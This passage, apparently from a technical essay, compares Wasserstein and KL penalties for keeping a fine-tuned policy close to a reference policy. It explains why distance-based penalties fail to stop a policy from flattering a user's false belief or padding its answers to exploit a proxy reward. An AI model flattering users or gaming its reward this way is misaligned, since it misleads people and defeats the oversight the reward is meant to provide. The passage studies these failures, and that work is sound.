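Similarity between tokens only weakly predicts similarity between responses. Na and colleagues compared each penalty with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Lower Wasserstein penalties were associated with more similar responses, but the correlations were only 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue. The correlations for the KL penalty were lower, at 0.17 and 0.02.

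A single token can change the meaning of everything after it. Suppose a user states a false belief and asks whether it is true. The reference policy usually begins with "No", and the new policy begins with "Yes". Embeddings often place opposites near each other because they occur in similar contexts, so a penalty based on embedding distance may be small for this change. If both policies continue from "Yes" in the same way, the rest of the flattering answer adds nothing to either this penalty or the KL penalty. But the KL penalty for "Yes" itself is larger if the reference policy rarely produces it.

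Measuring distance between whole responses would not solve the problem. A transport penalty protects gold reward only if similar responses have similar gold rewards. If moving a response by one unit of distance changes its gold reward by at most L, then a policy at transport distance T from the reference policy can lower average gold reward by at most L · T. But changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 adds one character and can turn safe advice into dangerous advice. Edits like this make L so large that the bound is useless.

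Semantic distance is no better as a measure of effort. Correcting the final digit of a long calculation can take far more work than rewriting a page in a friendlier tone, but the semantic distance is much smaller. Padding takes little effort and leaves the meaning almost unchanged, so a penalty on semantic distance would do little to discourage it. In the four-response example, every ordinary answer became a padded one when the penalty for padding was low.
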